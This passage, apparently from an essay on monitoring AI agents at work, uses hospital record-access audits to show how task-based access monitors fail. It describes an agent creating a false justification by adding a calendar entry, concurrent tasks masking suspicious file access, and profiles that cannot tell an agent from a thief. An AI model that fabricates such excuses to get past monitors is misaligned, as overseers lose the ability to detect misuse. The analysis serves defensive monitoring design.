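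A better approach is to record the task when the user makes the request, before the agent reads anything else, and then check the task against a record that the agent can't edit. In Fabbri and LeFevre's study, a document written by a doctor counted as a reason for that doctor to open a patient's record, so someone could have created an excuse by adding a note. An agent that can edit the employee's calendar could create an excuse in the same way, by adding an entry called "contract review".

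One account may also be used for several tasks at once. Epic, which makes health record software, testified that its system doesn't record a purpose each time someone opens a patient's record. It said one difficulty is that a user's role may involve several functions. If the agent checks contracts and prepares the expense report at the same time, the monitor likewise has to match each file to a task. If it accepts any file that fits either task, it will no longer flag the 40 contracts.

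### The right task can have the wrong actor

A task profile can't identify who is acting, because it is meant to fit anyone who does the job. The employee, the agent or a thief acting through either one would match the profile by opening 60 receipts, completing the report and sending it to the finance manager. The time taken may help distinguish the employee from the agent, but a thief can match the agent's pace.

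CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, describes a case in which someone using an emergency room employee's login viewed summary information on more than 763,000 patients between late 2009 and July 2011. Other staff in the same job normally viewed about 12,100. Many of the patients had gone to other emergency rooms, so the employee's job gave no reason to view their information. A check on the number of patients viewed, or on whether the task required viewing them, would have flagged the account.

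Neither check would have identified the person. The evidence that it was the employee was a username, a password login and a terminal in the hospital's log, which would be much weaker evidence if an agent had also been using them.
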